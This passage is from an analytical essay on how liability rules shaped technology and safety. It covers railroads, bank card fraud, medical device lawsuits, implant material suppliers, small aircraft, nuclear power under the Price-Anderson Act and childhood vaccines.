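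In this account, technology determines the law, and it is closer to Horwitz's account than Gifford suggests. Both say that judges eased the law because of railroads, but they disagree about whether the judges meant to put the cost on poorer people. Technology alone does not explain when injury suits increased. Kenneth Abraham and G. Edward White, whose work Gifford discusses, found that these suits surged a decade or two after railroads and streetcars had become common, and they attribute the surge partly to the repeal of the rule against victims testifying.

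The historians in this dispute were studying judges, and none of them measured the effect on the railroads. They would have had to compare investment in states that adopted the negligence rule at different dates to show that it made the network grow faster, and compare brakes or signals to show that it made trains more dangerous. The case that the law affected who bore the harm is much stronger, because Horwitz and Schwartz agree that injured workers, such as a brakeman who lost a hand between two cars, usually bore the loss themselves.

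The workers' position may also have affected design. Before the 1893 act, a railroad that fitted the automatic couplers already available would have saved little in damages to its own crews, so, as in the heater example, we would expect it not to fit them. But railroads also exchanged cars, so a new coupler was of limited use until other lines adopted a compatible one. That would have slowed adoption by any single company even under strict liability.

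### Two rules for card fraud

Unlike the railroad dispute, payment cards allow a comparison between two countries that used similar machines under different rules. In the United States, the Electronic Fund Transfer Act of 1978 limited the losses of customers who reported a problem promptly and made the bank prove that a disputed withdrawal was genuine. In Britain, the customer had to prove the bank wrong, and hardly any could show what had happened inside its computers.

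American banks therefore had more to lose from fraud, yet they spent less than British banks on preventing it, the opposite of what the heater example suggests. Ross Anderson, a Cambridge computer scientist who had studied fraud at cash machines, recalls in *Security Economics* (2012) that this puzzled him for years. The economist Hal Varian suggested that the cause was moral hazard, people's tendency to take less care over losses that fall on somebody else. The law had shielded British banks, so they grew careless, and an epidemic of fraud followed.

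Anderson's earlier work helps explain how banks could spend more on security and get less. In *Why Cryptosystems Fail* (1993), he surveyed how retail banking systems had failed. Their designers had prepared for code-breakers, but most frauds came from setup errors and bad management. In *Liability and Computer Security* (1994), he argued that many security systems exist at least as much to shed liability as to reduce risk, and that banks used theirs to shift liability onto customers. A British bank could benefit from an expensive system that stopped few thieves, if the system helped it persuade a court to blame the customer. An American bank usually had to refund the customer anyway, so it gained only from measures that reduced fraud.

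The amount a company spends on safety is a poor measure of the care it takes. Liability seems to have affected the kind of security that banks bought more than the amount. The evidence is one well-placed observer's comparison of banking systems that also differed in other ways; the United States, for instance, had thousands more banks. Varian's explanation fits what Anderson saw, but it came after the fact, and a comparison of similar banks before and after a change in the liability rule would be more convincing.

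The same incentive can affect how a payment system works for everyone. In a later letter about online fraud, Anderson criticised British banks for letting customers make large payments instantly from computers that might be infected. Such payments had once taken a day or two. He thought the banks took this risk because regulators let them pass much of the cost of the fraud on to customers. Many customers presumably liked the speed, so liability was probably only part of the reason.

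### Does liability discourage invention?

The heater example shows how liability could either encourage or discourage invention. Expected damages make a heater without a switch less profitable, which encourages the maker to design a better one, but they also make it less profitable to sell heaters at all. Business writers have commonly held that American liability law discourages invention. The management scholar Michael Porter wrote in 1990 that it was "so extreme and uncertain as to retard innovation".

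Viscusi and Moore (1993), in *Product Liability, Research and Development, and Innovation*, compared what large American manufacturers paid for liability insurance with how much they spent on research. Where expected liability costs were low or moderate, higher costs went with more research and more new products. Where the costs were very high, the relationship turned negative. At the average level of liability costs, liability raised research intensity (research spending relative to a firm's size) by 15%, so a firm that would have spent 4% of its sales on research would spend 4.6%. The link was stronger for research on products than for research on manufacturing processes, as one would expect if firms were redesigning goods to avoid lawsuits.

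These figures come mostly from comparing one firm with another, and a firm that makes complicated, dangerous products may have both high premiums and a large laboratory for reasons unrelated to the law. Viscusi and Moore's data also cover only 1980 to 1984, and product lawsuits have become much more common since. Still, the study shows that the firms with more liability were generally not the ones that had given up on research.

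Galasso and Luo's 2017 study of medical devices has a stronger design, close to the difference-in-differences comparison of two states. Some American states passed laws that reduced the liability of doctors and other medical practitioners. Device patents in those states fell compared with patents in states that had not changed the law, whereas they should have risen if liability were holding invention back. They probably fell because doctors who worry less about malpractice suits have less reason to buy equipment that prevents accidents. The comparison may understate the effect because device makers sell across state lines. The laws did not change the makers' own liability, though, so the result applies only to the liability of a technology's users.

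Fear of harm can redirect research even without a change in the law. In a series of accidents, CT scanners and radiation therapy machines gave patients in American hospitals far too much radiation. Galasso and Luo report that most of these accidents happened because hospitals had set the machines up wrongly. After *The New York Times* investigated, manufacturers brought out scanners with iterative reconstruction, a way of computing the image from X-rays that can cut the dose by as much as 80 to 90% compared with other methods. They also applied for more patents on radiation safety, as did firms whose machines had not been involved. The response was strongest among the largest manufacturers.

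It is unclear how much of that change to credit to law. Makers and hospitals both feared being sued over excessive doses, and this made hospitals more willing to pay for a safer scanner. But press coverage also frightened patients, and the makers advertised their low doses heavily, so ordinary demand may explain much of the change. Liability probably helped decide which features the engineers worked on, but iterative reconstruction also needs a great deal of computing power, which had only recently become cheap enough for routine scans.

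All these studies concern the prospect of being sued. In a 2024 paper, Galasso and Luo studied what happens when firms actually are sued. They followed 45 leading medical device firms across 2,089 categories of device from 1995 to 2020. They measured new products by counting each firm's applications to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices in the United States. The lawsuits they studied were multidistrict litigation, in which one federal judge handles the early stages of many similar claims. The sample had 37 such proceedings against 16 of the firms, covering 215,483 individual cases.

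Sued firms introduced about 40% fewer new products in the category at issue while the litigation lasted, typically about seven years. Their chance of submitting at least one new device in that category in a given year fell from about 37% to about 22%. Rivals that had not been sued also slowed down in that category, by about half as much. The sued firms' other lines of business did not suffer, even closely related ones. The firms put off bringing new inventions to market but kept inventing, as their patenting in the litigated fields did not fall and by some measures rose.

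The slowdown was much the same whether the firm won, lost or settled, and new products started to recover about two years after a proceeding ended, however long it had lasted. Galasso and Luo think that firms were waiting for the proceedings to end before releasing new products. In some states, lawyers for the injured can present a redesign as evidence that the original was defective, and lawyers who advise companies urge caution about changing a product during a suit. People in the industry told the two economists the same thing. The prospect of damages gives the heater maker a reason to fit the switch before the first fire, but a pending lawsuit can give it a reason to delay fitting the switch to next year's model. That delay comes from a rule of evidence and slow courts, and a legislature could change either without reducing what victims receive.

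Lawsuits and a drop in new products might also share a cause, such as problems with a firm's devices. Galasso and Luo used FDA reporting rules to address this. Between 1999 and 2019, the FDA let makers of about 100 kinds of device report many problems in summary form to an unpublished database, which received 5.8 million such reports. Lawyers search the FDA's public reports for clients, and those reports made a lawsuit more likely, while the hidden ones did not. The risk of being sued therefore varied separately from the number of problems. Using that variation, Galasso and Luo again found that lawsuits reduced new products, and by more than in their basic estimate.

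The other natural experiment came from a 2008 Supreme Court decision, Riegel v. Medtronic. It held that federal law preempts many state-law claims against devices that have passed the FDA's most demanding review, such as pacemakers. Devices cleared by a lighter process got no such protection. Suits over the fully reviewed devices then fell compared with suits over other high-risk devices, and the remaining suits were no longer associated with fewer new products. Perhaps they concerned manufacturing faults, which a firm can fix without changing the design. This test is less conclusive than the one based on the hidden database, because the decision also lowered the expected liability on future devices of the protected kind. That may have led some firms to bring out more products, whether or not anybody was suing them.

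In their strictest check, Galasso and Luo compared devices only within very narrow technical groups. The fall in new products was then half as large as in their basic estimate and only marginally significant. The effect's direction looks secure, but its size is less certain.

Lawsuits also seem to have made the devices safer. Products that firms introduced during litigation later had fewer reports of problems, and a smaller share of those reports involved injury or death. Products introduced after the litigation did even better. Nobody knows how many of each device hospitals used, so fewer reports could partly mean fewer sales, and doctors might have kept a controversial device away from their sickest patients. Patents provide a check that doesn't depend on sales. Galasso and Luo searched about 114,000 of the firms' patents for words such as "safe", "reliable" and "failure" in the title or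 abstract, and classed about 6.6% as safety patents. Sued firms filed more safety patents during litigation, both in number and as a share of their patents in the field, then returned to their previous level.

The device studies give the heater example qualified support. Liability pushed the design of medical devices towards safety and delayed new ones while suits were pending. The lawsuit study covers large firms, which can wait out seven years of litigation, in a single industry that also has to satisfy a safety regulator. Galasso and Luo note that a product lawsuit can threaten a small firm's existence. Their results were also much bleaker for medical implants, where the company being sued was DuPont, which supplied a material but did not make the implants.

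## When fear of lawsuits stops a product being made

Vitek, the leading American maker of jaw implants in the 1980s, put about five cents' worth of DuPont's material into each device. Estimates of DuPont's total revenue from these implants range from less than $100 to a few thousand dollars. Surgeons liked the implants at first, but they broke up inside patients and damaged the surrounding bone. After Vitek filed for bankruptcy in June 1990, patients filed 651 lawsuits against DuPont. DuPont won every case that went to trial, but its defence took ten years and cost more than $40 million. In *When Does Product Liability Risk Chill Innovation?*, Galasso and Luo (2022) studied how the episode affected the rest of the implant industry.

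A manufacturer can respond to the threat of damages by making its product safer, but a supplier often cannot, because somebody else designs the product. Suppose a chemical company makes a profit of 10 cents on the 50 cents' worth of plastic it sells for each space heater. Even with a tip-over switch, the heaters cause an average of $20 of harm each. If the chemical company expects lawsuits to cost it just 1% of that, or 20 cents a heater, it expects to lose 10 cents on every sale, so it stops selling to the heater maker. The chemical company loses very little because it has plenty of other customers, but the heater maker may lose its whole business. A fall in useful activity caused by fear of legal consequences is known as a chilling effect.

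The chemical company could instead charge a little more, which the heater maker would gladly pay. Galasso and Luo give several reasons why many suppliers of implant materials did not charge more. If a supplier charges one industry more, customers in that industry can buy the same material through wholesalers. Negotiating separate contracts with many small buyers can cost more than the sales are worth. The two sides also have to agree on how risky the product is, which became much harder after Vitek's collapse.

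In their model, a supplier sells a material that costs nothing to make, and the customers in its risky market value it at amounts spread evenly between 0 and 1. Each sale in that market brings an expected legal cost of *l*, so the supplier's most profitable price is (1 + *l*)/2. With no legal risk, the price is 0.5 and half of the possible customers buy. If *l* is 0.5, the price rises to 0.75 and only a quarter buy. Once *l* reaches 1, no customer will pay enough to cover the risk, and the supplier leaves the market. If the supplier earns most of its money elsewhere, its own research hardly changes. The model therefore predicts that invention will fall among the supplier's customers but not at the supplier.

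### Medical implants

Implant makers bought very little from the chemical industry. They used about 0.002% as much polyester yarn as other markets did, according to the House Judiciary Committee's *Biomaterials Access Assurance Act of 1998* (1998), a report on a bill to protect suppliers. Companies such as DuPont had sold to them for decades anyway, warning them to judge for themselves whether a material was suitable. Courts generally agreed that the maker of the finished device was responsible for its safety. DuPont therefore avoided paying damages, but it still had to defend itself 651 times.

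Dow Chemical and Dow Corning stopped supplying makers of permanent implants in 1992, amid a wave of lawsuits over silicone breast implants. In January 1993 DuPont told its customers that it would phase out such sales within about a year, citing "unpredictable and excessive costs". In a survey commissioned by a trade association of device makers, which had an interest in the result, about 60% of suppliers said they were unwilling to sell to implant makers, mainly for fear of lawsuits. Many of the remaining suppliers wanted proof that a buyer had enough insurance to cover them. The shortage extended beyond jaw and breast implants because the same few companies supplied materials for sutures, pacemakers and heart valves.

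To measure the effect on invention, Galasso and Luo compared American patents on implants with patents on other medical devices from 1985 to 1995. They searched the patents' text for words such as "knee", "stent" and "implantable", and classed a narrow patent category as an implant category if at least 80% of its patents concerned implants. They left out jaw and breast implants because the failure of those devices could have discouraged inventors directly.

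In a 2019 draft of their study, Galasso and Luo estimated that patenting in implant categories after 1990 was 36% lower than one would expect without the lawsuits. Before 1990, these categories averaged 0.52 fewer patents a year than other device categories. The other categories averaged 2.06 after 1990, so one would expect about 1.54 in the implant categories, but the actual average was about 0.56 lower. The two groups had followed similar trends before 1990, and the gap widened over time as more suppliers withdrew. Firms of every size filed fewer implant patents, though the six largest were less affected, perhaps because they could insure their suppliers or buy materials abroad. Applications to the FDA for the riskiest class of implants also fell, by as much as half in one estimate.

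Patients' fear of implants could also have caused the fall, as could implant makers' fear of being sued themselves. To separate these explanations from the shortage of materials, Galasso and Luo compared American firms with foreign ones. Foreign firms sold implants in the same American market, but they had easier access to suppliers outside the United States, who had less to fear from American courts. After 1990, implant patents by American firms fell sharply compared with those by foreign firms. British patents by applicants from outside the United States showed almost no effect. The comparison doesn't fully rule out implant makers' own fear of lawsuits, since a foreign firm that sells mostly at home also has less reason to worry about American juries. But hospital records showed no significant drop in implant operations, and device makers complained about vanishing supplies at a Senate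 hearing in 1994.

Galasso and Luo compared patents on silicone, polyurethane and other materials used in implants with patents on other chemicals, and found no significant change after 1990. Even DuPont's own patents showed none, so a study of the defendants alone would have missed the damage. This matches the model's prediction for suppliers with many larger customers.

Congress responded with the Biomaterials Access Assurance Act, which became law in August 1998. It mostly kept the existing rules on who was responsible. The House Judiciary Committee described the bill as writing the courts' existing protections for suppliers into statute. The larger change was to procedure. A supplier can ask a judge to dismiss the case at the start, and the injured person's lawyers generally cannot demand documents or testimony from it until the judge has ruled. A supplier loses this protection if it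 also makes or sells the implant, or if its material fails to meet the agreed specifications. In the committee's version, a judge could also bring a supplier back into the case after the trial if the supplier's negligence had helped cause the injury and the implant maker was unlikely to pay in full.

The Act is therefore a safe harbor with few conditions. A supplier has to keep to its role and deliver what it promised, but it does not have to do anything to make implants safer. By 2016, suppliers had invoked the Act in five cases and won all five.

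Implant patenting by American firms returned to about its old level, relative to other devices, within four or five years of the Act. The evidence that the Act caused this recovery is weaker than the evidence that the lawsuits caused the fall. By then, implant makers had also looked for other materials and offered suppliers better insurance, and the difference between the periods before and after the Act is only marginally significant. But patenting did not rise above its old level to make up for the earlier fall, so Galasso and Luo conclude that the inventions were lost and not merely delayed. They estimate the loss at $4.1 billion a year or more. That estimate does not fully allow for injuries the missing devices might have caused, which could be considerable, since Vitek's implant had passed the FDA's review.

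Of the five questions, this case is most informative about when and where. Implants existed throughout, but the litigation slowed the arrival of new ones, mainly in the United States. Some devices may never have appeared, though a count of patents cannot identify them. Galasso and Luo did not measure whether the designs that survived took a different form. The harm fell on Vitek's patients, whose manufacturer went bankrupt and who lost at trial against DuPont, and to an unknown extent on other patients who could have used any implants that nobody developed.

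### Small aircraft

DuPont could leave the implant market without much loss, but the makers of small aircraft depended on the product that exposed them to lawsuits. American manufacturers shipped about 18,000 general aviation aircraft, meaning civil aircraft other than airliners, in 1978. In 1994 they shipped 928. *General Aviation* (2001), a report by Congress's audit agency, GAO, says that by the end of 1986 Cessna and Beech had shut down most of their production lines for single-engine piston aircraft, the propeller planes that most private pilots fly. Piper, the other large maker, went into bankruptcy.

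The aircraft makers blamed lawsuits. California's supreme court adopted strict liability for defective products in 1963, other states followed, and families of crash victims began suing aircraft makers more often. A study for the manufacturers' trade association found that the industry's spending on claims and legal defence rose from $24 million in 1976 to $210 million in 1986. A maker could be sued over any plane it had ever built, and Cessna had been building them since 1927. In 1987 the three main makers estimated their liability costs at $70,000 to $100,000 per new aircraft. In 1990 a new single-engine piston plane cost nearly $112,000 on average.

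The cost per new aircraft overstates the role of lawsuits in the collapse. Much of the liability came from planes already in service, and the makers were spreading it over the few new ones they still sold, so the high cost per plane was partly a result of the collapse. If the industry had still been shipping 18,000 planes a year, $210 million would have come to less than $12,000 each.

Closing a production line does not end liability for old planes. DuPont could limit its risk by refusing to sell, but Cessna would still face suits over the planes it had already sold. In principle, the only lawsuits that should count against building a new plane are those it might cause. But the makers passed their liability costs on in higher prices, and buyers had the cheaper options of buying a used plane or building one from a kit. From 1989 to 1992, new single-engine registrations included more kit planes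 than planes from the traditional manufacturers.

The GAO consulted six aviation experts, who thought liability had played a large part but also named other causes. There were recessions in 1980, 1981–82 and 1990–91. Fuel and maintenance became more expensive, and Congress repealed a tax credit that had made planes cheaper for businesses. The boom of the 1970s had left thousands of used planes with useful lives of 30 years or more, and new models offered few improvements. Some people had turned to boating, skiing or sports cars, which require less training.

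Fuel use supports the experts' view that demand was weak. Consumption of aviation gasoline, which piston planes burn, fell from 520 million gallons in 1980 to 266 million in 1994, according to the Bureau of Transportation Statistics' *General Aviation Profile*. The number of student pilots fell by more than a third in the same period. A lawsuit against Cessna does not stop people from flying a Cessna they already own, so liability cannot easily explain why Americans flew less.

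In 1994 Congress passed the General Aviation Revitalization Act, which barred most lawsuits against the makers of small aircraft over planes and parts more than 18 years old. About 65% of the fleet was already past that limit, so the act immediately removed much of the makers' existing liability.

Cessna reopened its single-engine piston lines in 1996 and had shipped 3,000 of these planes by the time of the GAO's report. Shipments of all general aviation aircraft tripled, from 928 in 1994 to 2,816 in 2000. The economy was also booming, and companies had begun buying shares in business jets. But shared ownership mainly involved jets, and shipments of piston planes grew nearly fourfold.

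Two facts suggest that the Act had a limited effect. The average price of a new piston plane rose by 25% after inflation between 1994 and 1999, although manufacturers said they were building more advanced aircraft. Shipments in 2000 were still less than a sixth of their 1978 level. If liability had caused most of the collapse, removing much of that liability should have revived more of the industry, unless too many pilots had given up flying in the meantime. The most likely explanation is that weak demand shrank the market, while liability influenced when the big manufacturers stopped making small planes and when they resumed.

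The Act is therefore mainly relevant to when planes were made. It also shifted losses from crashes in old planes onto owners, pilots and passengers, who could no longer recover damages from the maker. Liability may also have made the fleet older and more reliant on home-built planes.

### Did pilots take more care?

Economists would expect people who cannot sue to be more careful. Changes in liability usually affect both manufacturers and users, so their responses are hard to separate. The 1994 Act avoids that problem because the manufacturer of an 18-year-old plane had settled its design long before the law passed. Pilots also have a lot of control over whether they crash. The GAO found pilot error in 80% of fatal general aviation accidents between 1994 and 1998, and mechanical failure in 13%.

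In *Product Liability and Moral Hazard* (2008), Helland and Tabarrok used aircraft registrations and accident records from 1982 to 2003 to compare planes on either side of the 18-year limit, allowing for age, model and year of manufacture. A plane had about a 0.74% chance of an accident in a given year, and losing the right to sue reduced that chance by about 11%. The published version puts the reduction at 13.6%, according to *Aviation, Liability Law, and Moral Hazard* (2013), Tabarrok's post on his blog, Marginal Revolution.

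Several checks support the result. Planes that turned 18 after 1994 showed almost the same fall in accidents as those already past the limit. When the economists reran the analysis as if the law had passed in 1987, they found no fall in accidents. A comparison of only 17- and 19-year-old planes suggested a drop of about 15%, but that estimate was too imprecise to rule out chance.

Owners and pilots without the right to sue retired old planes sooner and flew much less at night. They also seem to have taken more precautions, such as wearing seat belts, filing flight plans and having their planes inspected. These precautions appear only in accident records, which underrepresent careful pilots because they have fewer accidents. Helland and Tabarrok therefore looked at accidents that officials blamed entirely on the weather, since these should involve careful and careless pilots alike. In those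 accidents, the share of possible precautions that pilots had taken was about 10% higher after the Act.

Their claim that the Act saved lives is less secure. They estimated that an 11% reduction would have meant about 150 fewer accidents and 58 fewer deaths at 1993 levels. But when they separated accidents by severity, they found a drop only in minor accidents, not in those that destroyed or substantially damaged the plane. They put little weight on this breakdown because it relies on small numbers, but it makes sense, since pilots already had strong reasons to avoid a serious crash. They also caution against applying the findings to other products, because aviation is heavily regulated and pilots have a lot of safety information.

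*Strict Product Liability and Safety* (Nelson and Drews, 2008) found that liability also made flying less safe by discouraging people from buying new planes. Nelson and Drews estimated that the ageing of the fleet raised the accident rate by 25–35% between 1981 and 2000, and noted that home-built planes crash more often than factory-built ones. The accident rate fell from about 10 per 100,000 flight hours in 1982 to about 7 in 1998, but by their estimate it would have been lower with newer planes. They also attributed a 90% fall in sales to liability costs. If recessions and cheap used planes caused part of that fall, liability did correspondingly less harm to safety.

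Pilots' associations lobbied hard for the 1994 Act, even though their own members would lose the right to sue. They evidently thought that having manufacturers back in business was worth more. Their support is good evidence of what pilots wanted, but weaker evidence of what passengers wanted, since passengers lost the same right and have little control over how a pilot flies or maintains the plane.

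## Limiting liability to get an industry started: nuclear power and vaccines

In 1957, Congress limited liability for nuclear accidents because it wanted a nuclear power industry, and the United States had almost none at the time. Congress later protected the makers of small aircraft and the suppliers of implant materials, but only after lawsuits had helped to drive companies out of those markets.

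The US government had kept nuclear technology to itself since the Second World War. Contractors on the atomic bomb project often asked the government to promise to cover the cost of any nuclear accident, since they could not buy insurance against one. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 let private companies own and run reactors under licence, partly because other countries were developing nuclear power. Companies hesitated because nobody could tell them whether they would bear the whole cost of an accident. *Legislative History of Government Contractor Indemnification Under the Price-Anderson Act* (Brown, 2021), a study written for a group of nuclear contractors, reports that Congress faced the prospect of companies leaving the programme.

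Private insurers offered only limited cover for nuclear reactors. Rosenthal (1990), in *How the Price-Anderson Act Failed the Nuclear Industry*, treats their reluctance as a useful warning that the technology was dangerous. Insurers may also have been reluctant because they price a risk from past losses, and reactors had little operating history.

### How the Price-Anderson Act works

The Price-Anderson Act required each operator to buy private insurance, initially $60 million. The government promised to pay the next $500 million, in return for a fee of $30 per thousand kilowatts of heat output, or about $90,000 for a large reactor. The Act capped the industry's liability at the combined $560 million. Congress meant the arrangement to last ten years.

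The Act also makes the plant's owner responsible for paying claims, an arrangement known as channeling. If a faulty valve causes a release of radiation, the owner's coverage pays the public's claims, whoever made the valve. A valve maker therefore has much less to fear from selling to a nuclear plant than DuPont had from selling to implant makers. (Some proposals for AI liability use the same arrangement.) Channeling also simplifies litigation. After the accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979, one law firm represented all the defendants.

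Since 1966, nuclear operators have had to give up certain defences, such as the argument that a victim was careless, after a severe release of radiation. A victim then has to show only that the accident caused the injury. Rosenthal points out that this can still be very hard, because a cancer caused by radiation looks like any other.

In 1975 Congress started to replace the government's share with retrospective charges, which reactor owners pay only after an accident. The Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025) gives the current figures. Each site must carry $500 million of private insurance. If an accident does more damage than that, the owners of all 95 reactors in the scheme share the excess equally, up to about $158 million per reactor. The insurance and the charges together come to $15.5 billion, and a 5% surcharge can raise the total to about $16.3 billion. No owner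 has to pay more than $24.7 million a year for each reactor. If the damage exceeded the limit, Congress would decide whether to pay the rest.

The Price-Anderson Act was meant to be temporary but has lasted almost seventy years. In 2021 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American reactors, advised Congress to extend it by only ten years because companies were starting to introduce new kinds of reactor, according to Morgan Lewis' *NRC Concludes No Major Congressional Changes Necessary to Price-Anderson Act* (2021). Congress extended it to the end of 2065.

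No American nuclear accident has yet cost more than the first layer of insurance. Insurers paid about $71 million over Three Mile Island, including legal costs, and closed the last case in 2003. According to the NRC's *Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*, they advanced living expenses to evacuated families, some of whom returned what they had not spent. Damage to the public from the 2011 Fukushima disaster, in which three Japanese reactors released radiation, has passed $90 billion. The Congressional Research Service puts the liability limit for a similar American accident at $47.8 billion.

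The original limit of $560 million still applies to reactors under 100 megawatts, whose owners pay no retrospective charges. NuScale, an American company, has designed a plant with up to six reactors of 77 megawatts each in one pool of water. One insurance policy of at most $74 million would cover all six. NuScale may have had other reasons for choosing that size, but the law gives any designer a reason to stay below 100 megawatts.

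### What a cap does to safety

Suppose a reactor has a 1 in 100,000 chance each year of an accident that does $10 billion of damage to the public. The expected damage is $100,000 a year, so a safety measure that halves the risk is worth $50,000 a year. An operator liable for all the damage would spend up to that much on it. If the law caps the operator's liability at $560 million, its expected payments are $5,600 a year, and it would spend at most $2,800 a year on the measure.

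Even that figure is too high for the original Act. The operator's own insurance covered only the first $60 million, and the government's fee depended on the reactor's size, not its safety. Halving the risk would have saved the operator $300 a year in expected damages, and only if its insurer noticed the improvement and lowered the premium.

Under the present rules, the plant's own insurer would pay $500 million of the $10 billion. The other $9.5 billion, divided among 95 reactors, comes to $100 million each.

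| Who pays for a $10 billion accident | Operator's share | Yearly value to the operator of halving the risk |
|---|---|---|
| Operator pays everything | $10 billion | $50,000 |
| Operator pays up to a $560 million cap | $560 million | $2,800 |
| 1957 rules: $60 million of insurance, then the government | $60 million | $300 |
| Present rules: $500 million of insurance, then all reactors | $600 million | $3,000 |

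Under the present rules, the owners of the other 94 reactors, who do not run the plant, would gain the remaining $47,000 a year, or $500 for each reactor. Pooling therefore makes the industry bear the cost of this accident, but the plant that could prevent it bears very little. Legal Planet's *Risk Subsidies and the Future of Nuclear Power in the U.S* (2016) objects that pooling gives operators no incentive to consider the hazards of their own plants, though in this example the operator keeps 6% of the incentive.

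The first row of the table is not a realistic alternative, though, because a company cannot pay more than it owns. An operator with $2 billion in assets would go bankrupt before paying $10 billion, so even without a cap, the measure would be worth $10,000 a year to it.

An operator also has its own losses to avoid. After Three Mile Island, the NRC began to require insurance for cleaning up the site, and the minimum is now $1.06 billion. Halving the risk of a cleanup that expensive is worth $5,300 a year, almost twice the incentive that remains under the $560 million liability cap. The operator would also lose the reactor. The cap weakens the incentive to prevent accidents that hurt the neighbours more than the plant, and it removes more of that incentive the larger the accident.

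Nobody has measured how capping liability affects safety. In the 1990s the City of Toronto and other opponents challenged a similar Canadian limit in court. Their witness, the economist Ralph Winter, testified that a cap makes accidents more likely but that he could not estimate by how much.

### How large is the subsidy?

Some defenders of the Act deny that it subsidises anyone, since claims from an accident have never reached the limit. The economist Anthony Heyes replied in the policy magazine *Regulation* (2002) that if the government offered to pay for his car insurance, it would be helping him whether or not he crashed. That seems right, but the value of the help is very uncertain.

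Dubin and Rothwell (1990), in *Subsidy to Nuclear Power Through Price-Anderson Liability Limit*, made the first formal estimate of the subsidy. They used the premiums for the first $160 million of cover to infer roughly what insurers expected to pay for small accidents, and took the probability of a worst-case accident from an NRC estimate. Fitting a curve to these gave them the chance of an accident of any size, and from that the expected damage above the limit. They valued the subsidy at $60 million per reactor per year before 1982 and $22 million after 1988, when Congress raised the limit to about $7 billion.

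Eight years later, Heyes and Liston-Heyes (1998) found in a comment that Dubin and Rothwell had misread the insurance contracts and overstated the subsidy by a factor of four to ten. The correction lowers the estimate from $60 million to between $6 million and $15 million.

The estimates differ so much because the method uses the price of insuring small accidents to work out the cost of enormous ones that no insurer had ever covered, so any error in the small-accident figures grows as they are extrapolated. The method also assumes that insurers know the true odds and set their premiums accordingly. Heyes thinks nobody knows the odds, and calls this "symmetric ignorance". In his Regulation article he says he does not believe his own estimate is any closer to the truth than the one he corrected.

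He then guesses that the subsidy is between 0.5 and 30 cents per kilowatt-hour. That range is hard to reconcile with either estimate. A 1,000-megawatt reactor that runs 90% of the time produces about 7.9 billion kilowatt-hours a year, so even the highest recent figure he reports, $33 million a year, is only about 0.4 cents per kilowatt-hour. Either he thought both estimates were much too low or he made a mistake with his units.

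Rothwell later concluded that there had been "no direct subsidy", in a passage quoted in *Quantifying the Price-Anderson "subsidy"*, a post on the pro-nuclear blog Atomic Insights. He compared the Act with ordinary law, under which a company that caused a disaster would pay what it could and go bankrupt, leaving victims with less than the Act gives them. Heyes compared it with a rule requiring operators to insure against all the harm they might do. Their disagreement is therefore partly about what would replace the Act.

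### Did the Act make the industry possible?

The Congressional Research Service calls the liability limits "crucial" to establishing commercial nuclear power. Utilities and manufacturers ordered six reactors in the 1950s, 88 in the 1960s and 155 in the 1970s. When Congress was considering another extension of the limits in the early 2000s, Vice President Dick Cheney said that without it "nobody's going to invest in nuclear power plants".

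The timing fits, but the government was also helping in other ways. It opened its laboratories to companies, paid for the manufacture of reactor cores and gave away nuclear fuel. Demand for electricity had grown by about 7% a year for four decades, and utilities expected that to continue. One of the six orders in the 1950s was for the government's own demonstration plant at Shippingport, Pennsylvania. The companies said at the time that liability was holding them back. This kind of evidence was persuasive for Wi-Fi, where Tuch was explaining a design he had already built. It is weaker here because the companies were asking Congress for protection and had a strong reason to stress how much they needed it.

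Comparisons offer only weak evidence on whether nuclear power needed a liability limit to get started. Brown notes that Finland, Germany, Japan and Switzerland set no limit on nuclear liability, and all four have run nuclear plants. But their present rules are not evidence of what investors demanded when those plants were new, and bankruptcy limits what an operator can pay in any country. The NRC's authority to cover new American plants lapsed twice between 2002 and 2005, but utilities had stopped ordering reactors long before, so the lapses were not a good test of whether they would build without coverage.

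In the 1950s, Congress also considered a bill from Senator Albert Gore and Representative Chet Holifield under which the government would build six nuclear plants itself, at a cost of $400 million. The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which then both promoted and regulated nuclear power, opposed the bill, and it failed. If the Price-Anderson Act had failed instead, the United States would probably still have had reactors, but fewer of them at first, and the public might have owned them.

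Rosenthal makes the opposite complaint, that the Act led to worse reactors and eventually fewer of them. If it had expired in 1967 as planned, she argues, insurers would have made utilities build more slowly and carefully. Instead the cap encouraged them to build too many reactors, too large and too close to cities. The public then turned against nuclear power, and orders dried up. When she wrote, more than seventeen million people lived within fifty miles of the Indian Point plant in New York. A fixed limit is especially hard on people in such places because more victims would have to share the same sum.

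The industry overexpanded. Companies cancelled 75 plants between 1978 and 1985, including 28 already under construction. But Rosenthal's own account includes reasons that have little to do with liability. Growth in electricity demand dropped to 2.3% between 1973 and 1976, and the average cost of building a kilowatt of capacity rose from $161 around 1970 to $2,416 in the mid-1980s. Utilities also had an obvious reason to build near cities, where their customers were. The liability cap may have made crowded sites more attractive, but showing that would require knowing where utilities would have built without it.

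Safety regulation matters to both arguments, because a regulator can require the measures that a cap makes unprofitable. In the reactor example, the NRC could order the operator to adopt any safety measure that cost less than $50,000 a year. Heyes accepts this in principle but doubts that agencies do it well. The record of American regulators when most of the reactors were built is not encouraging. The AEC was responsible for both regulating and promoting the industry until Congress split it up in the mid-1970s. A 1977 government study of plant security found that one site had infrared alarms and a guard house with bullet-resistant glass, while another relied mainly on an eight-foot fence topped with barbed wire. In 1979 the NRC listed seventeen unresolved safety problems.

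Regulators also let utilities build first and settle safety questions later. In 1973 a licensing board ruled that the Shoreham plant on Long Island, about fifty miles from New York City, did not need a detailed emergency plan until the plant was finished. It proved impossible to agree on how to evacuate the area, and the finished plant never went into commercial service. Better regulation at the start would have changed where the plant was built or whether it was built at all. The poor safety that Rosenthal describes therefore has at least two legal causes: a liability cap that left operators with little to lose from harming the public, and a regulator that was slow to make up for it.

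Law both led the nuclear industry and responded to its requests. Congress opened nuclear power to private companies in 1954, when the government wanted a private industry but few companies were eager to enter. In 1957 it gave them the liability cap they had asked for as a condition of entering. When Congress later extended the cap, an established industry was lobbying to keep it.

### Childhood vaccines

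American companies had been making childhood vaccines for decades before Congress limited their liability. In the early 1980s, families who blamed the vaccines for injuries began to sue much more often. Lawsuits against three makers of the DPT vaccine, which protects against diphtheria, pertussis (whooping cough) and tetanus, rose from 4 in 1980 to 73 in 1984. The average amount claimed rose from $10.8 million to $46.5 million. By 1986 only two companies still made the DPT vaccine, one made the polio vaccine, and one made the combined vaccine for measles, mumps and rubella. Kim, Demir and colleagues (2023) add in *What Spurs Production and Innovation in the Vaccine Industry* that costs had been rising and the vaccine market was small compared with the drug market, so lawsuits were probably not the only reason companies left.

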